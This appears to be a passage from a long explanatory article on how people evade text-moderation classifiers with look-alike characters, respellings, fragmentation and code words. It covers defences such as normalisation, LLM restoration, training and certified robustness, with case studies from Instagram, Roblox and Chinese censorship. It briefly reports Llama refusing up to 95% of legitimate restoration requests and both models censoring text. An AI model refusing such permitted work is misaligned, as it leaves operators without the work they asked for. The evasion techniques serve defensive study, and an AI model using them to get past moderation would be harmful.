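| None | 0.64 | 0.53 |

NFKD makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents separate from their letters. As the worked example suggests, it didn't help against mainly Cyrillic look-alikes. Unidecode, a free program that writes other scripts in Latin letters, did better than Llama on real tweets. Its performance was probably limited because it converts letters by sound. The Cyrillic letter that looks like p stands for an r sound, so Unidecode turns it into r, while Unicode's look-alike table turns it into p. The study didn't test that table, which would have been the most useful comparison.

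Four hate-speech classifiers scored an F1 of 0.24 to 0.52 on the unrepaired tweets and 0.56 to 0.69 on GPT-4o-mini's direct restorations, almost the same as on human restorations (0.57 to 0.71). GPT-4o-mini's restorations still differed from the human ones by an average of 3.4 characters per tweet, but these differences apparently had little effect on the classifiers' performance.

Both models sometimes censored the text. When a swear word contained a look-alike, they might return it with asterisks, which removes evidence the classifier needs. Llama also refused some requests, and with one set of examples in its instructions it refused 95% of them. Refusals usually happened when the examples contained offensive language, which is hard to avoid when restoring offensive tweets. GPT-4o-mini never refused in the same test. Both models were old by 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

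The instruction to replace all non-Latin characters would work badly on Russian or Greek posts, and the study didn't test any. It also didn't measure the effect on harmless posts that quote a foreign word. An operator who can afford to send every post to a language model could instead ask it whether the post breaks the rules. Restoration makes more sense for the few posts in which a quick check has found mixed alphabets, or for preparing text for a classifier that the operator has already trained and trusts.

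### Training on altered text

An operator can also train the classifier on altered posts with the correct labels. These posts can come from real users or from a program that generates edits during training.

Cooper and colleagues did this with real tweets in 2023, using only the 700 of their 90,788 that were labelled. They divided the 700 into five parts and tested each classifier on each part after training it on the other four. Five of the seven classifiers reached an F1 above 0.85 without any repair of the text. The weakest reached 0.41, perhaps because its earlier training had covered only kinds of hate speech that were rare in the sample.

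It is tempting to conclude that the classifiers had learned to read look-alikes, but the 2025 study allows a check. It trained four of them on the same tweets in both the disguised and the hand-restored versions:

| Text for training and testing | Average F1 before training | Average F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Restored by people | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Disguised | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Training raised the average by 0.43 on disguised text, but also by 0.27 on text with no look-alikes, presumably because the classifiers learned how these annotators distinguished hateful text from merely rude text. More than half of the improvement on disguised text may therefore have had nothing to do with the disguises. The rest is still useful, and it came from only about 560 training examples.

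The training data also affects who gets flagged by mistake. Nearly every tweet in the sample was offensive and contained Cyrillic letters, so a classifier trained on it alone would have few harmless examples of posts with those letters. It could come to treat the letters themselves as a sign that a post is offensive, which would be unfair to people who write in both Russian and English. Adding harmless posts with misspellings or mixed alphabets should reduce this risk.

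Training a classifier on one kind of edit may not protect it against another. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that this usually protects well against the attack used in training and less well against others. For example, a classifier trained on swapped letters can still fail on invisible characters. When the training posts come from users who are trying to evade the classifier, those users can also influence what it learns.

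### Reading characters, bytes or pictures

Another approach is to have the model read single characters or bytes, so that it doesn't depend on finding whole words in a vocabulary. If "planet" is written with a Cyrillic a, a byte model receives seven bytes, five of which are the same as in the ordinary word and in the same order. This is a much smaller change than in a model with a vocabulary of whole words, where the single token for "planet" is replaced by several fragments.

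This doesn't make the model robust, since HotFlip's attack worked on a character model. A byte model also has to learn from examples that the two kinds of "a" look alike, because they share no bytes.

Longer inputs also take more computation. "Planet" is one token in the earlier example but six bytes. In a standard language model, part of the computation grows with the square of the input's length, so an input six times as long needs 36 times as much of that part. Designers can reduce this by merging neighbouring bytes inside the model, but this makes the model more complicated.

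A model that processes images of text captures the resemblance between a letter and its lookalike automatically, because the two produce nearly the same image. It also avoids the separate OCR step, in which an early misreading can permanently replace a letter with the wrong one. In SinoGlyphBench, however, images helped only against similar shapes from other scripts, not against characters split into their parts.

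### Proving that no edit works

All these methods leave open whether some untested edit would succeed. Certified robustness answers that question for one text at a time, with a proof that no set of up to k edits changes its label. Let F(x, y) again be the score that a classifier gives to label y, and d the Levenshtein distance. The guarantee for a text x with label y is

F(x′, y) > F(x′, z) for every other label z and every text x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ k.

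Searching through every possible x′ would take far too long. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid the search by calculating how much a single edit can possibly matter. Let g(x) = F(x, y) − F(x, z) be the lead of the winning label over another label. If G is a number such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × d(x, x′) for all texts x′,

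then each edit can reduce the lead by at most G, and the label is safe for k = ⌊g(x)/G⌋ edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a lead of 2.7 and a G of 1, the proof covers two edits. With several other labels, the smallest k counts.

They find G by working through the classifier layer by layer. At the input, one edit inserts a character's vector, removes one or replaces one with another, so the largest possible change depends on the lengths of those vectors and the distances between them. They then use each later layer's weights to calculate the most it can magnify the change. Multiplying these factors gives G. In an ordinary network the product would usually be too large to prove anything, so they train the classifier to keep it at 1.

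On AG-News, a collection of news items in four categories, the LipsLev method correctly classified and certified 38.80% of the items for k = 1 and 13.93% for k = 2. The other items aren't necessarily easy to attack, because the classifier may have got them wrong to begin with or the bound may have been too loose to prove them safe. The check takes a single run of the classifier and was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. According to the paper, no other method in its comparison could verify more than one edit.

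Two edits is still very few when an attacker can add a hundred invisible characters. LipsLev also works only for convolutional networks, a fairly simple design that passes small filters over neighbouring characters, though its developers hope to extend it to more complex models. Its proof covers only characters in the classifier's alphabet, so a Cyrillic letter must either belong to that alphabet or first be converted using the look-alike table.

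Huang and colleagues get larger numbers by counting edited words instead of characters and accepting a small chance of error. Their method, CERT-ED, makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes most of the words in each copy at random, and has a classifier label what remains, with each label counting as a vote. If it deletes 90% of the words and someone has altered four, all four are deleted in about 66% of the copies (0.9⁴), and those copies are just like copies of the original. The alteration can therefore shift at most 34% of the votes. If "spam" had at least 90% of the votes before the alteration, it still wins by at least 56% to 44%, but the proof would fail with five altered words.

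CERT-ED certified a median of 2 word edits for news items and film reviews, 6 for spam emails and one collection of unreliable news, and 8 for a collection of satirical news. All character edits within one word count together as one word edit, unless they add a space. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, and accuracy on unaltered text was 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points lower than without the method. CERT-ED used 5,000 copies of each text, 1,000 for the vote and 4,000 for the certificate, so it needs far more computation than LipsLev.

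CERT-ED is also a bad fit for short posts. If each word of a five-word insult has a 90% chance of deletion, 59% of the copies will be empty. CERT-ED suits emails and articles much better, and its largest certificates were for the longer texts.

A certificate is also a drawback when a small edit changes the meaning. "He is not a thief" and "He is now a thief" differ by one letter, and a classifier certified for k = 1 on the first sentence must give both the same label.

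### Choosing between them

No single defence covers every kind of edit, and the cheap ones deal mainly with hidden edits.

| Defence | Edits it stops | Cost | Likely errors on harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFKC | joined, raised and other variant characters | almost none | changed formulas and fractions |
| Look-alike table with skeletons | listed look-alikes, invisible characters, reordering | very low, with regular updates | words in other alphabets that resemble English ones |
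| Deleting invisible characters | invisible characters | almost none | damaged Persian, Malayalam, Sinhala and emoji |
| Drawing and OCR | all hidden edits except some look-alikes | moderate for every post | misread letters |
| Spelling correction | many misspellings | one extra small model | changed names, slang and dialect |
| Restoration by a language model | most look-alikes tested | high for every post | unknown for other scripts |
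| Training on altered text | edits like those in training | labelled examples | flags for writers who resemble the abusive examples |
| Character or byte model | none reliably, but softens many | longer inputs | no particular group known |
| LipsLev | any one or two character edits, on some texts | lower accuracy | missed changes of meaning |
| CERT-ED | any edits to a few words, on longer texts | thousands of runs per text | missed changes of meaning |

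An operator would normally combine several of the methods in the table. Deleting invisible characters in English text and replacing look-alike characters in words that mix alphabets has almost no downside, and an abuse filter for English should probably do both. Spelling correction is a harder choice because it changes more harmless text. None of these methods is meant for code words.

### Testing against someone who knows

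A defence nearly always looks good against attacks that predate it. When Boucher and colleagues tested OCR, they reused sentences that their search program had altered to fool the translation model alone. They did not search for edits that would fool OCR and the model together. This hardly matters for invisible characters, since no search can make them appear in the image, but it matters a lot for look-alikes, because an attacker could search for characters that people recognise and OCR doesn't. Blessing, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) described OCR as the main existing defence and attacked it directly.

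The same caution applies to the restored tweets. People wrote them to get past Twitter's filters of the time, not GPT-4o-mini. If a platform used such a restorer, its users would see which of their posts disappeared and could drop the spellings that no longer worked. Cooper and colleagues found new look-alikes every year in the tweets from 2009 to 2022, so a table that covers all of today's look-alikes will become outdated unless someone updates it.

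Keeping the defence secret gives only limited protection, because attackers who see only the classifier's labels can do almost as well as those who see its scores. Query limits would slow attackers down, at least if each works alone.

A fair test therefore gives the attacker the whole system, including every cleaning step, and lets the search for successful edits start again. The attacker should also be free to change the kind of edit, say from look-alikes to misspellings, because a defence can score well against one kind while only moving people to another. The operator needs to run the same system, at the same threshold, on harmless posts in all the languages its users write, because otherwise a cleaner that deletes everything except English letters could get the best score.

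Certified robustness is the only method here that doesn't depend on predicting what the attacker will try, because its proof covers every possible combination of up to k edits. But an attacker who knows k can get outside the proof's coverage by making k + 1 edits.

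## Many users against a detector that stays the same

When people copy an altered spelling from one another, the total effect depends largely on how many of them use it. This effect is easy to calculate if the operator never retrains the detector.

### Recall when some users alter their text

Let p be the participation rate, here the share of rule-breaking users who alter their text. Let r0 be the detector's recall on plain text and r1 its recall on altered text. If these users all post equally often, a share 1 − p of the violating posts is plain and a share p is altered, so

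overall recall = (1 − p) × r0 + p × r1.

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, and 10,000 of them break its rules. Its filter catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts that are unaltered and 40% of those with altered characters. These numbers are all invented.

| Participation rate | Plain posts caught | Altered posts caught | Recall | Violating posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 90% | 1,000 |
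| 0.1 | 8,100 | 400 | 85% | 1,500 |
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 2,000 | 65% | 3,500 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,000 | 40% | 6,000 |

At a participation rate of 0.5, the filter catches 6,500 posts instead of 9,000. Each additional 1% of users who join in reduces the number caught by 50, whether they join early or late, because an altered post has the same 60% chance of getting past this filter however many people use the trick.

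The change looks worse to the platform's readers than to someone watching recall. The filter catches 28% fewer violating posts, but the number that stay up rises from 1,000 to 3,500.

The line is straight only if r1 stays the same as more people join. If latecomers copy the spelling badly, r1 rises and each of them lowers detection by less. In the formula, p is a share of violating posts rather than of users. If a tenth of the users write half of the violating posts, and they alter all of their posts while no one else does, p is 0.5.

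An r1 of 0.4 may be too low for ordinary users. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Yiran and colleagues, 2023) describes a database of altered spellings that people have used online. Altering a quarter of the text with these spellings reduced the accuracy of Google's Perspective by nearly 10%, far less than attacks that search for the most damaging edit. This result doesn't give a value for r1, because it measures accuracy rather than recall. But if r1 were 0.8, recall at a participation rate of 0.5 would still be 85%. Repairing each message before classification also raises r1, which reduces the loss of recall at every participation rate.

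### A tracker's falling count

The same formula applies to a tracker that counts posts about a subject. Suppose people write 10,000 such posts a day, and the tracker finds 90% of the plain ones and 40% of the altered ones. If half of the writers alter the keyword, the count falls by 28%, from 9,000 to 6,500, although people discuss the subject as much as before. The count would be the same if nobody altered anything and interest in the subject dropped by 28%. The count is the number of posts multiplied by the tracker's recall, and nobody can work out both from the count alone. For a hashtag counter that only finds exact matches, r1 is 0, so a participation rate of 0.5 would halve the count.

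Adding more keywords helps only if someone can think of them. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (2017), King, Lam and Roberts asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing the word "healthcare". The median list had eight words. Together the participants named 149, but 66% of those occurred to only one person, and no two people gave the same list. Almost all the words were easy to recognise as relevant once named. Recalling every possible misspelling would presumably be harder than listing ordinary words, as the participants did.

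An incomplete list can also distort the tracker's measure of people's opinions. When King and colleagues selected tweets with each participant's list for a second subject, the Boston Marathon bombing, the average tone varied widely from list to list. They point out that people often choose their wording because of their opinion, so a tracker that misses certain wording also misses the opinions expressed with it.

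Le and colleagues found the same problem with altered spellings. They searched for tweets from November 2021 with the ordinary spelling of three words, then with the altered spellings as well:

| Search word | Negative tweets, ordinary spelling | Negative tweets, altered spellings included |
|---|---|---|
| vaccine | 46% | 61% |
| democrats | 67% | 87% |
| republicans | 66% | 84% |

The direction of the change is believable, since some of these spellings are insults in themselves, such as "democRATs", but the size probably isn't. If the wider search simply added tweets to the original results, the added tweets would have to make up at least 61% of the combined results for "democrats", even if every one of them was negative. Most people writing about the party probably didn't alter its name. The search service may have returned a limited number of tweets for each spelling, which would give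 rare spellings too much weight. A tracker that uses only the ordinary spelling probably underestimates hostility, but these figures can't show by how much.

### Checking with a random sample

Telling evasion from fading interest requires looking at posts that the tracker didn't select. The simplest way is to draw posts at random from everything on the platform and have people read them. If the tracker's count has fallen but 1% of the sample concerns the subject, the same as last month, interest has not changed and the tracker is missing posts.

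The same kind of sample measures a filter's recall. In a random 10,000 of the million posts, readers would find about 100 violations, and the operator could look up how many of those the filter had caught. At a participation rate of 0.5, it would have caught about 65, which gives a recall of 65% with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 65% from 90%, but not to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

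Rare violations are much harder to measure this way. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi and Nimar S., 2020) describes a large network that has people review a small sample of the items its automated models left up. For some policies, only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 breaks the rules, and on many days the reviewers find none. At a rate of one in 10,000, a simple random sample of 10,000 items would contain no violations about 37% of the time. The network therefore reports an upper limit for the share of violations instead of a best estimate.

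*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to violating content. To find more violations in each sample, it favors items that many people saw or that the enforcement classifiers score as risky. The calculation corrects for this, so if two items had the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be picked, that one counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, samples chosen using the risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen without them.

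This check still works when altered spellings fool the classifiers that supply the risk scores, because the scores only affect which items the software picks. An altered post with a low score is less likely to enter the sample but counts for more when it does. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative in a simulation, the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%, while the margin of error grew by 63%.

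The labels are a greater concern. A language model labels Pinterest's samples, and the share of violations it reports is

measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share).

If 0.1% of views go to violating items, and the model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views, the measured share is 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. A language model may also misread the same altered words that the filter misreads, and the check would then miss those violations too. Pinterest has people label a random part of each sample, which should reveal these missed violations if that part contains enough altered posts.

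Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area and can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. In the earlier example, a participation rate of 0.013 would increase the missed posts by 6.5%. A check as precise as Pinterest's might therefore detect the change quite early, assuming that people view the altered posts about as often as the other missed ones. An increase in visible violations could also mean that people are breaking the rules more often, but if the filter's removals fall at the same time, evasion is the more likely explanation.

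Some platforms publish figures of this kind. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube sends reviewers a sample of viewed videos to estimate what share of views goes to videos that break its rules. These figures can show outsiders whether more violations are getting through, but they don't help a researcher tracking a hashtag. That researcher would need a random sample of posts, or could perhaps follow a fixed set of accounts and read everything they write.

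### How a crowd can give itself away

A larger group can also be easier for the operator to find. Suppose everyone who alters a violating post mixes two alphabets in one word, and that 0.5% of harmless posts do the same for innocent reasons, such as brand names or typing errors by people who write in two languages. With 990,000 harmless posts a day, a check for mixed alphabets flags 4,950 of them. The number of violating posts it flags grows with the participation rate:

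| Participation rate | Violating posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4,950 | 67% |

At a participation rate of 0.01, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 posts to find 60 that the filter had missed. At 0.5, they would read about twice as many and find 3,000. If they judged every post correctly, overall recall would rise from 65% to 95%, which is higher than before anyone altered their posts. A trick that works well for a few people can therefore lead to more posts being caught when half of the group uses it.

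The operator still can't delete everything the check flags, because half of the flagged posts are harmless even at a participation rate of 0.5. Other users can also make the flag less useful by adopting the spelling as a joke. If 2% of harmless posts contained it, only 20% of the flags would be correct at the same participation rate.

### One shared spelling or thousands

A group can agree on one altered spelling, or each member can invent a different one. A shared spelling is easier for readers, who learn it once and can then search for it. But the operator can learn it too, and then adding one entry to a list catches every post that uses it, even if there are 5,000 a day.

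If those 5,000 posts contain 5,000 different spellings, a list of a hundred spellings catches only a hundred posts. However, a reader who searches for one spelling of a hashtag will not find the others, so the hashtag does little to help strangers find the posts. Individual spellings make more sense in posts that reach readers without a search, such as messages to followers.

Different spellings may also have more in common than they appear to. CrypText groups words by sound, using a modified version of Soundex, an old method for matching surnames. Soundex turns a word into a short code in which similar-sounding consonants share a digit, and the modified version also treats some similar-looking characters as the same. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" get the same code. When someone looks up a word, the program returns the entries that share its code and, by default, are within three character edits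 of it. An operator can therefore find many variants without thinking of them first, and a person can check the results.

CrypText's database contains over two million word forms in more than 400,000 sound groups. The total includes correctly spelled words and counts different capitalisations separately, so the number of invented disguises is smaller. Most of the forms came from public collections of online text, many of them about abuse or rumours, and a program regularly adds new ones from Twitter. The system can also search Reddit for the variants of a word and plot how often people use them and in what tone, which gives a tracker some of the data it was missing. CrypText cannot find code words that neither sound like the original nor resemble it.

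Many Chinese words sound alike, so a replacement is often an ordinary word or part of one. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015), Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert studied replacements that varied from post to post on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. They estimated that coping with these replacements would take the site's censors an additional 15 hours of human labour per day for each censored keyword.

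The estimate is based on the harmless posts that happen to contain the same characters, about 47,000 a day for each keyword. A fast censor can read about 50 posts a minute, so checking one day's posts for one keyword would take 15.7 hours. Blocking all the matches automatically would avoid this work, but with 422 keywords it would remove nearly 20 million posts a day, or about 20% of everything on the site.

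The true figure could be higher, because the 47,000 is an average for one replacement and each keyword had about twenty. Watching for all of them could take up to twenty times as long. The figure could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that people read every match. At the 2025 price quoted earlier for GPT-4.1, having a language model read 47,000 posts would cost about $32, though the model might not work out what the replaced words meant.

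Readers had some trouble with the replacements too. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues showed each of 608 altered posts to three native speakers, who were told that some words had been replaced. For 605 of the posts, at least two of the three reported no difficulty understanding the content. But readers recovered all the original keywords in only about 30% of individual readings, and at least half of them in about 60%. Apparently they often got the gist without knowing which person or event the post was about. If a group had always used the same replacement for a word, its readers could have learned what it meant.

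### Where sudden effects come from

A fixed detector's recall falls linearly as more users participate, but a system that relies on the detector can still change suddenly. Suppose a site lists a hashtag as popular if its tracker counts at least 7,000 posts a day. With the tracker described earlier, the count drops below 7,000 when the participation rate passes 0.4, and the hashtag disappears from the list. The few people who bring the count below 7,000 each alter no more text than those who joined before them.

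Queues for human review can produce a larger jump. According to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), platforms typically use two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to human reviewers. An edit that lowers a post's score from the top range to the middle doesn't fully evade detection, but it still creates work for a reviewer. Platforms have few reviewers for the number of posts. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer.

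When reviewers have almost no spare time, a little extra work can cause a long delay. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) simulated Facebook's review system. In one example, the reviewers had 1,660 hours available and 1,601 hours of work, and a post waited an average of 189 seconds for a decision. Moving another queue to the same team increased the work by only 3%, to 1,653 hours, but raised the average wait to 1,343 seconds, about seven times as long.

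This happens because posts arrive unevenly. A team with time to spare can clear a busy hour's backlog in the next quiet hour, but a team that is 99.6% busy takes a very long time to catch up. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is inversely proportional to spare capacity. In the Facebook example, spare capacity fell from 59 hours to 7, so the model predicts a wait about 8.4 times as long, close to the simulated result.

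Altered spellings can have the same effect. Suppose the operator in the mixed-alphabet example has enough reviewers for 13,000 posts a day and already sends them 5,000 posts for other reasons. The flags add 4,950 harmless posts and up to 10,000 violating ones:

| Participation rate | Posts to review each day | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12,450 | 550 |
| 0.30 | 12,950 | 50 |
| 0.35 | 13,450 | none, backlog grows by 450 a day |

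The simple model predicts that the average wait becomes eleven times as long between 0.25 and 0.30. Just above 0.30, the reviewers can't keep up. At 0.35, the backlog after a month is about 13,500 posts, more than a full day's work. The filter classifies each post as well as before, but every post in the queue waits longer, including those by people who altered nothing. If posts stay up until a reviewer reaches them, one user's edits can keep another user's violating post visible for longer, even though the filter scores the two posts separately.

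*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) offers some evidence that human review times are uneven. On the social network Bluesky, labels that seemed to come from human moderators had more variable delays than automated ones. However, the labels that involved people were guessed from the delays themselves, with no independent way to check.

An operator can keep a growing queue from making every review late. Makhijani and colleagues describe ranking posts by how many people are likely to see them, so that reviewers reach the most widely seen ones first. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected harm from relying on the filter outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts. As the queue gets longer, fewer posts qualify, which prevents the sudden jump in waiting times. The rest keep the filter's decision, so as more users take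 part, more of the altered posts that the filter has missed stay up without review.

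## What happened when communities changed their spelling

The participation rates in the last few tables were invented, because few people have measured real ones. But researchers have followed some communities whose members changed their spelling together. The best-documented case began in April 2012, around the time Instagram started to restrict hashtags used to promote eating disorders. Instagram blocked searches for some and put a health warning in front of others, and members began to respell the hashtags.

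### Seventeen hashtags and their variants

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied this community in *#thyghgapp* (2016), using about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues reused the data in 2017. Their paper, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, explains how the first team collected it in late 2014. Instagram blocked searches for many of the restricted hashtags, so the researchers started with nine related ones that still worked. They collected posts with those nine for 30 days, listed the 222 most common hashtags, and removed the ambiguous ones and those about recovery. They then used the remaining 72 to collect 6.5 million posts.

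They then checked the 200 most popular hashtags in those posts by hand and found 17 that Instagram had restricted. For each one, they wrote a search pattern loose enough to match respellings, and people reviewed the matches and kept those with the same meaning. This produced 672 variants, about 40 per original hashtag.

Stewart and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance to measure how far each variant was from its original. A post with several variants counts in more than one row of the last column.

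| Edits from the original | Different variants | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The variants furthest from the original spelling spread fastest. Among people at the same stage of membership, the odds that a post contained a variant four edits away rose by about 4% a week, doubling roughly every four months. The odds for variants one edit away fell slightly.

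These numbers probably overstate how inventive the community was. The most common variants at a distance of one include "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which are ordinary words, not disguises. At distances of three and four, the most common variants include versions of a single hashtag with the digits 1, 2 and 3 added to the end, sometimes with an underscore. Adding three digits counts as three edits but takes little ingenuity, so part of the growth in "complex" spellings may be the spread of one agreed hashtag.

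Chancellor and colleagues also compared the communities that formed around the variants with those around the originals. Participation and support were 15% to 30% higher around the variants, and the other hashtags in those posts expressed more self-harm and more toxic and vulnerable content. These differences could come entirely from who stayed, rather than from the restriction making people worse. The people who learn a new spelling are likely to be the most committed members, and those who left when their hashtag stopped working no longer appear in the data.

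### Whether the restriction caused it

On Instagram, the average share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restriction than before. Spellings change online all the time, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. For comparison, Stewart and colleagues turned to Twitter, which did not restrict these hashtags, and sampled 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that used the same hashtags or their variants.

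Only 15.0% of the tweets contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. The share on Twitter differed by 3.4 points between the periods before and after April 2012, which could easily be chance. The reported test implies a margin of error of about four points, so even the largest plausible change on Twitter was well short of 13.1 points. The variants on Twitter were also much closer to the original spellings. Of the 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had one that was more than a single edit from the original. Those tweets were well under the 140-character limit, so lack of space doesn't explain why there were so few.

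This is decent evidence that the restriction caused most of the respelling, but it isn't an experiment, and Instagram differed from Twitter in other ways. For example, its users were slightly more likely to be women. Instagram never published the date of the restriction, so the researchers estimated it as 1 April 2012. Instagram released its first Android app that week, which brought in many new users. They might have changed the community's habits without any restriction, though it's hard to see why they would have respelled the restricted hashtags in particular.

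The 51.9% figure is less reliable than the change over time. In late 2014, posts whose only relevant hashtag was blocked were hard to find, while posts with a working variant were easy to find, so the data would overstate how common variants were in every year. This would affect the before-and-after comparison less, because the researchers searched for old and new posts at the same time and in the same way.

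The data can't show whether the restriction worked. Half the community may have given up while the rest became more active, or hardly anyone may have left. To find out, researchers would have had to follow individual members from before April 2012, including those who stopped posting.

### Who used the strangest spellings

Stewart and colleagues found that two groups used the spellings furthest from the original: newcomers, meaning people within ten weeks of their first post with one of these hashtags, and people who went on to stay for a long time. The effects on whether people used any variant at all were small. Members who stayed at least ten weeks were 4.33% more likely to use one than members who left sooner.

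The paper describes members as starting with extreme spellings and later returning to standard ones, but its coefficients support a weaker claim. Added up for one person over time, they imply that a 54% chance of using a variant at the start falls to about 52% after 40 weeks. For variants four edits away, the person's odds rise by about 2% a week. Newcomers' odds were rising by 4% a week, so each new wave of members started with higher odds than the last, while existing members' odds rose more slowly.

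Why newcomers would lead is unclear, but Stewart and colleagues suggest three explanations. Newcomers may want to prove that they belong, or to claim a hashtag as their own by making it unusual. Some may also have been old members who came back under a new name after Instagram closed their accounts, and who took more care this time. Instagram's data did not include account creation dates, so the study could not separate returning members from true newcomers. If many were returning members, the finding is about people who had just learned what the filter caught.

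The more distant spellings also drew slightly more likes. Each extra edit went with very roughly 1% to 3% more likes, but there was no measurable difference in comments. The comparison was between posts by the same person, so the result doesn't merely reflect popular members choosing odd spellings. Having a variant made no difference to likes once the distance was taken into account. The extra likes may not mean that members admired the spelling itself, since an agreed hashtag that everyone searches for would also bring in likes.

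### A spelling as a badge

An altered spelling that begins as a disguise can become a sign of membership because it takes some effort to learn. Outsiders who search for the ordinary word never see it. Anyone who uses it correctly must have spent time with the group or known someone who had, which gives other members a reason to trust them. If the platform stopped filtering the ordinary word, members could still use the altered spelling to tell insiders from outsiders, so they might keep it.

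Rachel Moran, who researches COVID-19 misinformation, describes this effect among opponents of vaccination in *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021). People who understand a code feel part of an "in" group and may trust a claim more because it comes from another member. Moran also says that some users treat a closed account almost as a badge of honour, and that people immediately follow the replacement account because the closure has made its owner more credible.

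If people respell words only to get past a filter, they should use ordinary spellings where there is no filter, whereas people who respell words to show they belong to a group should keep doing so. The tweets about eating disorders mostly fit the first prediction, since 85% had no variant and nearly all the rest had a trivial one. At least in that community, evading the filter seems to have come before showing membership.

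### Trying again in Roblox chat

Instagram users had to guess whether a hashtag still worked, but users of Roblox, a games platform popular with children, find out immediately whether a word is blocked. Roblox's software checks each chat message before other players see it and replaces any text it blocks with a row of hash signs, so the sender can see which words failed and try again.

Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded public chat in four popular games in 2024 and 2025, on servers for ages 9+ and 13+. Roblox offers researchers no direct access to chat, so they recorded the screen and used a program to extract the text. They collected about two million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had partly or fully masked between 4% and 5% of the messages. The researchers used a language model to help find harmful conversations that had got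 through, and confirmed cases of grooming, harassment, threats and sexual content.

To study evasion, they read 12,612 messages by 94 users whom Roblox had masked often. They looked at what each person wrote after the software had masked something, and sorted the responses into six techniques:

| Technique | What the user does | Does it alter characters? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-line fragmentation | spreads a word or sentence over several messages | no |
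| Lexical retry | rewords the sentence, or writes digits as words | no |
| Altered spelling | respells the masked word | yes |
| Code word | uses an abbreviation or substitute | sometimes |
| Leet speak | replaces letters with similar digits or symbols | yes |
| Probing | tries one version after another to see what passes | often |

Fragmentation appeared most often in the messages Kaushik and Hasan read. It gets past a filter that judges each message separately, and correcting the spelling would not help because every fragment may already be spelled correctly. They recommend judging a stretch of conversation instead. Because doing this for every player would take too many resources, they suggest concentrating on users whose messages the filter has already masked many times. For altered spellings, they recommend lightweight pattern matching with an up-to-date list.

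The order of events makes this better evidence of intent than a misspelled hashtag. Many Roblox players are children who are still learning to spell, so an odd spelling alone means little. An accident is much less likely when the software masks a word and the same person sends a distorted version seconds later. The masking also lets senders test spellings against the filter almost as freely as attackers can in a laboratory. A failed attempt seemed to lose them only one line of chat, and the same people kept trying.

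The study can't show how common these techniques are. The researchers picked the 94 users, less than 0.1% of those recorded, from people with at least seven masked messages. They stopped reading when new users no longer revealed new techniques, which works well for listing techniques but poorly for counting them. The study also doesn't give a success rate. That would require the number of altered messages that Roblox masked, and a masked message shows only hash signs, whatever the sender typed.

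The recording method may also have distorted the spellings. The reading program often misread hash signs as the letter H or the digit 4. Several of the study's examples of disguised swearing end in a 4, so some of them might be masked text that the program misread. The program also discarded messages that were more than 85% similar to another. If someone resent a 40-character message with one four-letter word changed, the two versions would be 90% similar, so the program could have deleted some of the retries the researchers were looking for. This would make altered spelling look rarer, relative to fragmentation, than it was.

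### An interview, a script and a vaccine

Other cases are well known but have no comparable data. In March 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published an interview with Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital. She described how the hospital had reprimanded her after she shared an early warning about the new coronavirus. The article vanished from Chinese websites within hours. Readers reposted it in many forms, including with emoji, in Morse code, in Latin letters and as backwards text.

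Most of these versions changed far more than a few characters, and some were nearly unreadable without a decoding tool. Someone who only wanted to spread the information would have chosen something easier to read, so the stranger versions make more sense as protest, or as a game that showed other readers how many people objected to the deletion. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many copies the censors removed or how long the others lasted.

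In May 2021, during the fighting between Israel and Hamas, some people posted in Arabic without the dots, hoping that Facebook's software would not recognise the words. Some Arabic letters, such as those for b, t and th, have the same basic shape and differ only in the number and position of their dots. Early Arabic manuscripts often left out the dots, and a fluent reader can usually work out the words from context, though more slowly.

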